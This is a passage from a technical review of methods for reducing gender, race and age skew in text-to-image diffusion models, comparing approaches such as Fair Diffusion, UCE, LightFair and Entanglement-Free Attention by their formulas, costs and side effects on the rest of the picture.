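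The labels may also be unreliable. Brack and colleagues first tried to score their edits with a classifier that was over 95% accurate on photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy fell below 20% for some attributes on generated faces, so they used human labellers instead. Friedrich and colleagues relied on FairFace. Its errors in a test by Lyu and colleagues suggest that the true shares of women were somewhat higher than reported.

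The method also worked for age and on other models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly generated people who looked between 20 and 39. With the three age descriptions, the typical share of each age group (0–19, 20–39, and 40 or over) was within 4 percentage points of a third. Fair guidance also reduced the gender skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF (which works on pixels instead of latents) and Paella (which builds pictures from a fixed set of tokens). These tests covered the same 150 occupations and are good evidence that the method does not depend on one architecture.

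The clearest failure was the prompt "dishwasher". It mostly produced images of kitchen appliances, and the images were difficult to steer by gender. A search of the training data also found mostly appliances. Changing the prompt to "a person who washes dishes" might have helped, but Fair Diffusion doesn't change the prompt, so any ambiguity in it remains.

### The wording of the instructions

Friedrich and colleagues generated another 37,500 pictures with each of four alternative sets of instructions. The table gives the versions that promote women; to promote men, they swapped the genders.

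| Setup | Promote | Suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Main | female person | male person |
| Alternative 1 | female person | male person, female person |
| Alternative 2 | female person | nothing |
| Alternative 3 | female gender | gender |
| Alternative 4 | female person | female person, male person, non-binary person |

All four alternatives reduced the skew, but none brought the medians of both groups into the band. Promoting one description without suppressing the other came fairly close, which suggests that promotion accounts for most of the effect. Alternatives 1 and 4 suppress the same words they promote, so part of the guidance cancels out. Alternative 3 depends on how well Stable Diffusion represents the concept of "gender", and that representation seems to be very weak.

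Friedrich and colleagues conclude from alternative 4 that non-binary instructions are fragile. The words "non-binary person" had little influence there, probably because the model had learned little about them. But these words appear only in the list of terms to suppress, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the system promoted "non-binary person". FairFace could not have measured that result, because it labels everyone as female or male.

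The strength of the guidance affects the result as much as the wording of the instructions. Friedrich and colleagues chose fairly low settings to change the pictures as little as possible. Stronger settings would enforce the instructions more reliably but alter more of each picture. Using separate settings for each wording might narrow the gap between them.

### Who fills in the lookup table?

A lookup table can correct bias only for the concepts someone has added to it. Friedrich and colleagues say that any user can set one up, and they hope that later systems will detect biased concepts automatically. Their experiment did not test the table, because they applied fair guidance to every occupation, whether or not the model was biased for it.

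In real use, the table might have an entry for "firefighter" but miss "the crew putting out a house fire". It might also match "a firefighter's helmet on a shelf", where there is nobody to steer, or "a male firefighter", where the user has already specified the gender. Missed prompts keep the model's default. If women make up 5% of the people by default and 46% with steering, and the table matches 80% of the relevant prompts, the overall share of women is 0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 38%.

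Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the table with a language model in *Beyond Overcorrection*. They built DivBench, a set of 60 short prompts. Twenty, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open, while the others, such as "pope" and "samurai", imply one of them. They first steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 at random on every prompt, which gave more variety but also changed people whose gender or race the prompt had implied, as Gemini did with Vikings.

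For each prompt, Llama 3 then completed a sentence about the person's gender and descent several times, and a majority vote decided which attributes to leave open. Steering only the open attributes produced fewer inappropriate changes than random steering and much more variety than the unmodified model.

Putting the language model's choices directly into the prompt worked even better, adding more variety with fewer mistakes. This weakens the original case for a separate steering instruction. Language models can now find the right place for "female" in a prompt, and newer image models follow prompts more closely than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. However, DivBench is small and did not measure how much of the original composition each method preserved, which is the other reason for steering.

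### What users can control

One argument for user control is that filtering training data has drawbacks. Friedrich and colleagues cite Nichol and colleagues, who filtered a model's data to reduce bias. The model remained biased and generalised less well. Filtering would also require a separate dataset and trained model for each definition of fairness, which only a few organisations can afford. With Fair Diffusion, anyone who can run the model can change the definition by changing a probability.

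This control works only for concepts that the user can describe and the model has learned. For the prompt "A photo of a happy couple", the instructions "homosexual" and "gay" often produced two men, and getting two women required the word "lesbian". A user who didn't notice this would still leave out female couples. Example pictures could in principle replace words, but someone would still have to recognise the bias before finding examples of it. The guidance also draws on whatever the model associates with a description, and Brack and colleagues warn that edits inherit the model's gender stereotypes.

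The same setting can make a bias worse. With p = 0 and a q_m of 0.98, only 2% of the firefighters would be women, which may be fewer than the model shows by default. Friedrich and colleagues call for ways to detect such misuse. It would be hard to detect from the settings alone, since someone illustrating a history of an all-male fire brigade would choose the same ones.

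## How do methods that change embeddings, internal features or weights work?

Fair Diffusion corrects the noise prediction without changing what produced it. Other methods intervene earlier, by changing the text embedding before it reaches the denoising network, the network's internal values during generation, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that stay the same from one picture to the next. All of these methods have to make the same prompt produce women in some pictures and men in others, in the right proportion, a problem that attribute sampling solves with a random draw.

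### Removing a direction from an embedding

The difference between the embeddings of "a man" and "a woman" gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it indicates which way the prompt leans. Projection removes that component. Let e be the prompt's embedding and û the direction, scaled to length 1. The embedding closest to e with no component along û has the form e − kû. Setting its product with û to zero gives k = e · û, so

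e′ = e − (e · û) û

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "a man" is (0.3, 0.4) and "a woman" is (−0.3, −0.4). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so it serves as the unit vector û.

| Prompt | Embedding | Component along û | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| A nurse | (−1.1, 0.2) | −1.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.5 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

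Each prompt is now as close to "a man" as to "a woman". The two prompts still differ, which they must for one to produce a fire engine and the other a hospital ward.

An embedding that leans equally toward men and women may not produce equal numbers of each in the pictures. The denoising network learned from pictures in which helmets and hoses mostly appeared with men, so what remains of "firefighter" in the embedding after projection can still lead it to draw men. Projection also gives every picture for a prompt the same embedding, and no step assigns a gender to each picture, so the share of women depends on what the network produces from that embedding. It could be 50% or 10%, or many of the faces could look neither clearly male nor clearly female.

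Projection can make the skew worse. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested debiasVL, a 2023 projection method that also brings the embeddings of pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method raised the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.67 to 0.98, so almost every occupation showed a single gender. But in *LightFair*'s test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same method roughly halved the gender imbalance.

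### FairImagen: projection with noise

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, combine projection with a random shift. They start from a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and look for a matrix P whose columns are the directions worth keeping. They choose P to minimise

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the prompt embeddings vary, so the first term rewards keeping the directions that carry most of their content. B has one row per group, built from that group's embeddings, so the second term penalises keeping directions along which the groups differ. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The projected embedding is e′ = PPᵀe. Keeping fewer directions made the pictures more balanced but less faithful to the prompt.

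The random shift comes next:

e″ = e′ + ε · δ · ν_g

Here ν_g points from the average of all the labelled prompts to the average for group g, δ is a random draw from the positions of that group's prompts along this line, and ε sets the strength of the shift. Because δ is random, pictures for the same prompt start from different embeddings. Fu and colleagues found that faces could look overly neutral without the shift.

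Fu and colleagues also varied the shift for pictures of firefighters. With no shift, the pictures still leaned male, so the projection had not removed all the skew from the firefighters' embedding. Balancing the pictures required a shift in the female direction. They attribute this to a surplus of men in the labelled prompts. In a separate comparison, the full method had a gender fairness score of 0.455. The score was 0.136 without the projection and 0.167 when noise in random directions replaced the shift, so the method needs both parts.

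The main test used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. The gender fairness score rose from 0.167 to 0.56, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means a single gender. With two genders, the score is twice the share of the less common one, so that share rose from about 8% to 28% on average. With so few pictures per occupation, even a balanced model that drew genders at random would score only about 0.77 if the score is calculated for each occupation and then averaged.

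In the same test, writing a gender into each prompt scored 0.732. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone has to tailor the prompts by hand, but a language model tailored prompts well in the DivBench test.

### Embedding Arithmetic: adding a direction

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, do without projection. Their system draws a group for each picture and adds that group's direction to the embedding:

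e_target = e + α · v_A

The method finds the direction v_A for "female" by taking the embedding of a prompt for a female doctor and subtracting the embedding of the same prompt for a doctor. It repeats this for nine other occupations, averages the ten differences and scales the result to length 1. A lookup table holds 14 such directions, for two genders, four racial groups and their eight combinations. FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and the method changes only one summary embedding from CLIP.

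The result depends heavily on the strength α. FLUX's carpenters switched from male to female at about 0.75, but its nurses switched from female to male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the people stopped looking like members of the occupation. Sambandham and Schön used 1.25 in their main test, which covered four occupations not used to derive the directions. The table gives the gender scores for FLUX.1-dev, with 100 pictures per occupation. The score is entropy, so 1 means equal shares and 0 means a single gender.

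| Occupation | Original model | Adding gender directions | Adding combined gender and race directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Entropy falls slowly at first as a split becomes less even. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a split of 63 to 37, and 0.68 to a split of 82 to 18. Nurses fell short because a strength of 1.25 is too weak for such a strong default. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, flight attendants were the difficult case, reaching only 0.39 with the gender directions, or about 92 to 8. A developer could set the strength separately for each occupation, but would first have to measure how often each instruction succeeds, as with Fair Diffusion.

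The "male" and "female" directions were also positively correlated rather than opposite. Sambandham and Schön suggest that both contain something like "a human subject", so adding "female" is not the same as subtracting "male". They also warn that a single direction acts on the whole image, so a prompt for a team of doctors could produce a team of one gender.

### Text Embedding Steering: a new shift for every picture

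*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) introduced Text Embedding Steering, which calculates the shift separately for each picture instead of looking it up. The system first generates a rough preview from every seed. CLIP ranks the previews by apparent gender, and the system assigns "male" to one half and "female" to the other. This sets the gender mix in advance, and most pictures that already show the assigned gender can keep it.

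Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, the system repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts a shift Δe in the embedding to reduce

L = −λ₁ log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) ] + λ₂ (1 − s₀) + λ₃ ‖Δe‖²

CLIP measures how similar the estimated picture is to the assigned gender (s₁), the other gender (s₂) and the original prompt (s₀). The first term falls as the person looks more like the assigned gender, the second keeps the picture close to the prompt, and the third keeps the shift small. The number τ controls how sharply the first term responds to differences in similarity, and the λs set the weight of each term.

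The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 pictures for each of six occupations. The gender score, Bias-O, measures how unequal the groups' shares are, with 0 meaning equal, and it fell from 0.85 to 0.26. The scores and margins for the original model and the rival methods are identical to those in *LightFair*, so they do not count as a second measurement.

The method also makes one correction before the repeated ones. On its own, that first correction barely changed the score (0.82 to 0.81), while the repeated corrections alone lowered it to 0.29 and the two together to 0.25. The repeated corrections, which account for nearly all of the drop, also need the most computation. Each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and peak memory use rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes.

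### Distribution Guidance: correcting a batch

The UNet in older diffusion models squeezes its representation of the picture through a narrow middle layer. Researchers call the values there h-space, and they carry information about the person long before the picture is clear. Parihar and colleagues used this in a 2024 method called Distribution Guidance. They train a small classifier to read an attribute, such as gender, from the h-space values. The system then generates a batch of pictures together, averages the classifier's outputs to get a predicted share p̂, and compares it with a target p*. At each step it changes the h-space values h_i of every picture i to bring the two closer:

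h̃_i = h_i − γ ∇_{h_i} D(p̂, p*)

D is a distance between the predicted and target shares, ∇ gives the change in h_i that would increase D fastest, and γ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the classifier gives four pictures of firefighters probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 of showing a woman. The average is 0.20 and the target is 0.50. If the classifier is a simple logistic one, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p, the guidance pushes each picture in proportion to p(1 − p), or 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.05. The most ambiguous picture gets about five times the push of the most clearly male one. The guidance therefore tends to change the gender shown in borderline pictures but not in clear ones.

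Four ambiguous faces could also meet a target of 0.50, as with the average scores in the audit by Rahman and colleagues. The method also needs a batch, because if a user asked for one picture and the target were an equal split, the guidance would push that face towards ambiguity.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) quotes the original results for pictures of faces from Stable Diffusion. The fairness discrepancy for gender, measured as the L2 distance from equal shares, fell from 0.317 to 0.024. This is roughly a change from a 72/28 split to a 52/48 split. The prompts named no occupation, so the method did not have to overcome an occupational stereotype.

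### DiffLens: adjusting individual features

A single value in h-space usually contributes to several concepts at once, so changing it can alter more than the intended attribute. DiffLens, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, tries to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's values h as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

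h ≈ b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j, and z_j is the feature's strength in the current picture. The researchers find the features that influence an attribute such as gender and then change their strengths. Changing z_j to z′_j adds (z′_j − z_j) d_j to the layer's values.

This resembles Embedding Arithmetic, except that the directions come from the image model's own activity instead of from pairs of prompts. They need not match human categories neatly. A feature that seems to represent women might respond mainly to long hair, and strengthening it would then produce long-haired people of any gender. Someone has to check what each feature does, and choosing its strength does not by itself set a share. (Entanglement-Free Attention, a related method from 2025, intervenes in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture.)

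### SelfDebias: clusters without labels

Distribution Guidance needs a classifier for each attribute, so someone must decide in advance which attributes matter. SelfDebias (Korada et al.) replaces the classifier with clusters that it finds automatically.

1. The system generates 2,000 pictures from a general prompt and stores their h-space values.
2. It trains a small network to predict each finished picture's CLIP embedding from those values. Clustering the raw h-space values had produced groups that did not match gender.
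3. It sorts the predicted embeddings into clusters, choosing the number that separates them best, and then splits the larger clusters again.
4. When generating new pictures, it estimates how close each one is to every cluster, averages over the batch, and adjusts the h-space values to reduce the KL divergence from a target distribution.

For pictures of faces, the first two clusters happened to match gender. Balancing them reduced the fairness discrepancy for gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.317 to 0.009. With finer clusters, the discrepancy fell from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age. These reductions were smaller because the clusters mixed race, age and gender.

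Equal shares for clusters can mean unequal shares for groups. The target gives a cluster at depth d a weight of 1/(d + 1), so clusters at the same depth count equally. If the women split into three such clusters and the men into two, the target is 60% women. The formula allows this imbalance, although it did not occur in the test on faces, where the gender score stayed at 0.015 even with the finer clusters.

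A cluster may also have nothing to do with fairness. For "a photo of food on a table", the method found a vegetable cluster and a burger cluster, and increased the number of burgers in a sample from one to five. Korada and colleagues present such results as an advantage, since no list of biases could cover every prompt. But a person still has to look at the clusters to judge whether balancing them makes sense.

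### Training weights towards a target distribution

Shen and colleagues build the target into the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training to change its behaviour. In each round, the model generates a batch of pictures from a prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender, race or age of the largest face in each. The program then assigns each picture a target.

The method uses random sets of labels drawn from the desired distribution and matches each set to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible. For the same four firefighters, with a target of 50% women, a set containing two women assigns those labels to the two pictures that already look most female. The first picture, which looks most female, is labelled "woman" unless the set contains no women, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

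| Picture | Classifier's probability of a woman | Chance of being labelled "woman" | Target | Confidence in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 94% | Woman | 94% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 69% | Woman | 69% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 31% | Man | 69% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 6% | Man | 94% |

The distributional alignment loss compares the classifier's outputs with these targets:

L_align = (1/N) Σ_i 1[c_i ≥ C] · (−log h_{y_i}(x_i))

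For picture x_i, y_i is the target, c_i is the confidence in that target, and h_{y_i}(x_i) is the probability that the classifier gives to it. The bracket is 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold C and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 80%, only pictures 1 and 4 count. Picture 4 already looks male, so it adds only 0.05 to the sum. Picture 1 adds 0.80, so training mainly pushes the model to make that person look more clearly like a woman. Unlike the average in Distribution Guidance, these targets do not reward an ambiguous face. Further terms keep the picture similar to the original and the face realistic.

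Next, the program must calculate how to change the weights to reduce the loss. The exact calculation traces the effect of each noise prediction through all the later denoising steps. Multiplying so many effects together makes the result grow far too large, and in a trial with a similar loss, 1,000 rounds of training achieved nothing. Shen and colleagues instead treat the latent at each step as a fixed input and give every step equal weight, which makes the training work. They mostly trained the text encoder, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

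In one study, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, with 60 pictures for each. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from about an 84/16 split to a 62/38 split. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, since even a balanced model would average about 0.10 with 60 pictures.

Training only five artificial words, placed in front of every prompt, worked almost as well (0.24). Training both the text encoder and the denoising network reduced the gap further, to 0.17. But when Shen and colleagues trained the denoising network, it sometimes learned to change the classifier's label without changing the gender people saw, so they recommend changing the text encoder instead.

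#### A target of 25% old people

The method handles uneven targets unchanged. If the target is 25% old people, the random sets contain fewer "old" labels. In a batch of four, the oldest-looking person has a 68% chance of being labeled "old" and the next oldest has a 26% chance. Only the first chance is above half, so the targets are one old person and three young ones.

Shen and colleagues set this target, counting people aged about 40 and over as old, while also balancing gender and race. They applied it within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by making White women young and Black men old. The share of old people averaged 24.8%.

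The original model already produced 20.2% old people on average, so the change in spread across occupations is better evidence than that average. The standard deviation of the share fell from 26.3 to 9.1 percentage points. The original model had shown senators only as old people, for example, while the trained model produced close to 25% old people for most occupations.

### Unified Concept Editing: one calculation instead of training

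Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes weights without any rounds of training. It works on the cross-attention layers, where the denoising network reads the text embedding. Each of these layers multiplies the embedding c of a word by a matrix W. UCE looks for a new W that gives chosen outputs v*_i for the concepts to edit, while keeping the old outputs for a list of concepts to protect. It minimises

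Σ_i ‖W c_i − v*_i‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where i runs over the edited concepts and j over the protected ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

W = ( Σ_i v*_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

An example with single numbers in place of matrices and vectors shows the compromise. Suppose the old weight is 2, the concept to edit is c = 1 with a desired output of 3, and the protected concept is c = 2, whose output is 4. The formula gives W = (3 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2.2. The edited concept now produces 2.2 instead of 3, and the protected one produces 4.4 instead of 4. Real matrices have more freedom, and concepts with perpendicular embeddings do not interfere with each other. But the embeddings of "doctor" and "nurse" are not perpendicular, so editing one concept affects the other.

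For an occupation such as "doctor", the desired output combines the occupation with attributes such as "male" and "female":

v* = W_old (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the attributes' embeddings. The formula does not give the values of α that produce equal shares, so the researchers generate pictures, measure the shares, adjust the values and solve again.

The original evaluation used a deviation ratio, which is 0 for an equal split and 1 for a single gender. Korada and colleagues quote its results, in which the ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.07 for librarians, from 0.42 to 0.06 for teachers, from 0.58 to 0.20 for analysts and from 0.78 to 0.20 for doctors. Other teams got weaker results with their own prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues found that the average gender gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.59, and *LightFair* reported that Bias-O rose from 0.73 to 0.78. As with audits,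 methods are best compared within a single test.

### LightFair: retraining the text encoder

LightFair also changes weights, but only in the text encoder, and its training does not require generating a picture and tracing the error back through every denoising step. For each occupation, it first generates pictures of each group, such as male and female doctors, and averages their CLIP embeddings to get a centre for the group. It then trains the encoder, using LoRA, until the neutral prompt is equally far from every centre. The main loss is the standard deviation of those distances:

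ℓ = √( (1/K) Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² )

where s_i is the distance to the centre of group i, s̄ is the average distance and K is the number of groups. If "a doctor" is 0.70 from the men's centre and 0.76 from the women's, the loss is 0.03. Two smaller terms make the quality of the pictures similar across groups and stop the embedding from drifting too far.

The finished encoder has the same weakness as projection, because it produces one embedding per prompt and the starting noise still determines the gender. *LightFair* proves that equal distances give equal shares, but under assumptions that real models satisfy only roughly. In the main test, Bias-O for gender fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1, so a good part of the skew remained. The faces did not become more ambiguous. Of 100 pictures of doctors, 5 were close to the classifier's boundary between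 male and female, compared with 6 from the original model.

To preserve the composition, the system uses the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and then switches to the new one. This suits older models better than FLUX.1. Chakraborty and colleagues found that gender becomes recognisable very early in FLUX.1, so the switch would probably come too late. In a preliminary test on a version of Stable Diffusion with a transformer, LightFair reduced the score only from 0.33 to 0.29, although that model was less skewed to begin with.

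Developers can target an uneven mix by multiplying each distance in the loss by a weight. The original model showed doctors as men nine times out of ten, and the researchers tried two other targets, 70% men and 30% men. The weights don't directly set these shares, so developers have to find the right ones by trial and error.

### Access, cost and control

All of these methods require more access than companies usually give to users of their image generators. Users can add "female" to a prompt for ChatGPT or Gemini, but they cannot change the embedding, the internal values or the weights. The methods are therefore useful to the companies and to people who run open models.

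| Method | What it must access | Preparation | Time per picture | Needs a list of attributes? | How to set the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairImagen | Text embeddings | Labelled prompts | About normal | Yes | Indirectly, through the noise |
| Embedding Arithmetic | Text embeddings | Averaged prompt differences | About normal | Yes | Probability of drawing each group |
| Text Embedding Steering | Embeddings, and gradients through the model | None | About 12 times normal | Yes | Number of pictures assigned to each group |
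| Distribution Guidance | Internal values | A classifier for each attribute | 1.6 times normal | Yes | Target shares for the batch |
| DiffLens | Internal values | A sparse autoencoder | One small extra network | Yes | Feature strengths, by trial |
| SelfDebias | Internal values | 2,000 pictures and clustering | 1.9 times normal | No | Target shares for clusters |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | Weights | Classifiers and training | Normal | Yes | Target shares in training |
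| UCE | Weights | Repeated solving and measuring | Normal | Yes | Attribute strengths, by trial |
| LightFair | Text encoder's weights | Pictures of each group and training | About normal | Yes | Distance weights, by trial |

The times for Distribution Guidance and SelfDebias come from Korada and colleagues, who also measured preparation time. Distribution Guidance needed 2.9 hours per attribute and SelfDebias 3.6 hours per family of prompts. Changing the weights takes more time at the start but adds hardly any afterwards, so it suits a service that generates millions of pictures. Someone who needs a few dozen might prefer Text Embedding Steering despite the wait.

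*LightFair* reports training times for two methods that change weights, 2.4 seconds per round for its own method and 14.4 seconds per round for the fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues. Total training time also depends on the number of rounds. The same comparison lists 860 million trainable parameters for UCE, which is about the size of the whole denoising network, but UCE changes only that network's cross-attention layers.

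The methods also differ in how easily someone can change the target later. With Embedding Arithmetic, as with Fair Diffusion, a user only needs to change a probability. After fine-tuning, a new target requires more training, and people who download the model may not know which target its developers chose.

Corrections to different parts of a model can be combined, but this does not always reduce bias more than using one alone. In the gender tests in *LightFair*, LightFair alone scored 0.30 on Bias-O, where lower is better. Adding it to the fine-tuning method by Shen and colleagues lowered that method's score from 0.38 to 0.23, but adding it to UCE gave 0.31.

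## What else changes when a model is steered?

A correction that changes who appears in a picture may also change their clothes, the room behind them or the sharpness of the image. An audit that only counts faces will not detect these other changes.

One cause is attribute entanglement, in which a model represents an attribute together with other things that often appeared with it in the training pictures. If those pictures showed Black men in poor neighbourhoods more often than White men, the model's direction from "White" to "Black" also encodes some of that difference in neighbourhood. Adding the direction to a picture of a man then changes his face and also makes the neighbourhood look poorer.

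*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men from a narrow range of racial groups. UCE and Interpret Diffusion, a 2024 method that adds learned directions to the h-space values, produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the materials and style of the houses. Some of the houses now looked poor or run-down. The evidence is a handful of pictures, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

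Suppose a corrected model draws 100 pictures of men, 25 from each of four racial groups. If 12 of the Black men but only one of the White men stand in front of a run-down house, the racial groups are equally represented, but the pictures still link race with poverty. The original model may have drawn too few Black men for anyone to notice such a link.

### Comparing the same picture before and after

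To measure these changes, Park, Lee and colleagues generated each picture with and without a correction, from the same noise. They used 36 occupations and 160 pictures for each. One set of prompts named only the occupation, and another added a fitting place, such as a hospital for a nurse.

They removed the person from both pictures in each pair and compared the rest using PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is higher when the pixels are more alike, and LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. They also compared the whole pictures by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from DINO, an image model. This second comparison catches changes to things on the person, such as a doctor's stethoscope.

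They measured the remaining skew with the deviation ratio from the UCE evaluation, extended to K groups:

DR = max_a |N_a/N − 1/K| / (1 − 1/K)

N_a is the number of pictures showing group a, and N is the total number of pictures. As before, a value of 0 means the groups have equal shares, and 1 means all pictures show a single group. The table gives the results for prompts that mention a place.

| Method | Gender skew | Background PSNR | Race skew | Background PSNR |
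|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | – | 0.55 | – |
| UCE | 0.49 | 16.8 | 0.41 | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.56 | 19.3 | 0.37 | 16.5 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 14.0 | 0.23 | 13.7 |
| Concept Algebra+ | 0.02 | 15.1 | 0.12 | 14.2 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 29.7 | 0.06 | 28.6 |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 28.6 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10, and a PSNR of 13.7 to an error of about 53. Concept Algebra+, which the researchers adapted from an earlier editing method, balanced gender slightly better than their own method but changed far more of the background. A low PSNR doesn't show that a correction added a stereotype, because moving a wall slightly to the left also lowers PSNR.

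### Entanglement-Free Attention

Entanglement-Free Attention, or EFA, works in the cross-attention layers, as UCE does. For each patch of the picture, these layers score how relevant every word of the prompt is and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. EFA draws an attribute at random, adds the words for it to the list, and uses a small network to predict their scores:

softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP(z)]) [V, V_a]

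QKᵀ/√d holds the ordinary scores, and AP(z) holds the new ones, which the network predicts from the picture's features z. V holds the information from the prompt, and V_a holds the information from the attribute. The softmax turns each score s into a weight proportional to eˢ.

Suppose a patch of the face gives "firefighter" a score of 2 and "photo" a score of 0, which makes their weights 88% and 12%. If EFA adds "female" with a score of 2, the weights become 47% for "firefighter", 6% for "photo" and 47% for "female". On a patch of wall, EFA might give "female" a score of −6. Its weight is then about 0.03%, so the wall hardly changes.

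The network learns where to give high scores from 2,000 generated pictures per attribute, each with a mask that marks the person. If the prompt already contains "female person", a penalty pushes the weight of the added words towards zero everywhere. If the prompt contains "male person" but the noisy picture shows a woman, the network is trained to help recover the woman inside the mask, while a penalty keeps the added weight near zero outside it. EFA needs no mask when it generates new pictures.

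The masks account for only part of the method's advantage in preserving the background. On prompts that named only an occupation, the background PSNR for the gender correction was 32.5 with masks in training and 29.3 without them, compared with 22.6 for the best earlier method. A version that handles gender, race and age together increased the time per picture from 3.69 to 3.98 seconds.

Park, Lee and colleagues give example pictures but no scores for scenes with several people, many objects or a particular cultural setting. EFA varied the people's race and kept the layout, but struggled where Stable Diffusion had not drawn the faces clearly enough.

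### Why the usual quality scores miss stereotypes

Correcting a model for gender should not change its picture of an empty street. To test this, the same researchers took 14,926 captions of photographs without people and compared the pictures the corrected models made from them with the original model's.

| Gender correction | FID from the original model | CLIP similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|
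| None | – | 26.17 |
| EFA | 0.23 | 26.03 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 1.92 | 25.79 |
| UCE | 11.65 | 25.17 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 15.78 | 24.80 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of pictures. An image network called Inception turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

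Lower values mean more similar sets. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its prompt, here multiplied by 100.

Neither score would reliably detect the run-down houses. For example, two sets of pictures could each have a quarter of the houses run-down, with those houses spread evenly over the racial groups in one set and all belonging to Black men in the other. The average features could be the same. The covariances would differ slightly, but FID combines that difference with thousands of others into one number. If the comparison set consists of real photographs with the same link between race and poverty, adding the stereotype could even improve the score.

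CLIP similarity has a different weakness. A run-down house matches the word "house" as well as a smart one does. In *Debias Anything* (2026), the score stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected model's for every method and attribute, and the paper concludes that none of the methods sacrifices fidelity to the prompt. But a stable score is weak evidence that nothing else in the pictures changed. A more direct test would be to have a vision-language model rate the condition of every house and compare the ratings between groups.

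### Quality loss in learned prompts

Entanglement can also damage the picture itself. ITI-GEN, a 2023 method, learns three artificial words for each group from reference photographs and adds them to the prompt. It trains them by minimising

L = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔP)

where ΔI is the difference between two groups' image embeddings and ΔP is the difference between their prompts. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *FairQueue*, point out that photographs of smiling and unsmiling people also differ in pose, hair and accessories. The artificial words therefore pick up all of these differences. Some of the resulting pictures showed dogs, vague cartoons or several distorted faces.

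The researchers traced the problem by examining the cross-attention layers. The learned words drew attention to scattered parts of the background, and even "of" and "a" became unusually active. The picture was still spoiled when the model started with the learned words and switched to an ordinary description such as "smiling", but it came out well when the order was reversed. The damage therefore happens in the early steps, which set the overall layout.

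The remedy, FairQueue, uses the plain prompt for roughly the first fifth of the generation steps, then switches to the learned prompt and gives the learned words extra weight to compensate for the late start. For smiling, FID fell from 88.6 to 80.0 and the gap from equal shares fell from 0.124 to 0.069. For gender, FID barely changed (78.9 to 78.3) and the shares stayed the same. All these tests used headshots of "a person", which are easier to balance than occupations with a strong default.

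Fu and colleagues included both methods in their main test of FairImagen. Higher scores are better in every column. Prompt match is a rescaled CLIP similarity, and picture quality is a score from MUSIQ, a model trained on human ratings.

| Method | Gender fairness | Prompt match | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.769 | 0.528 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.809 | 0.621 |
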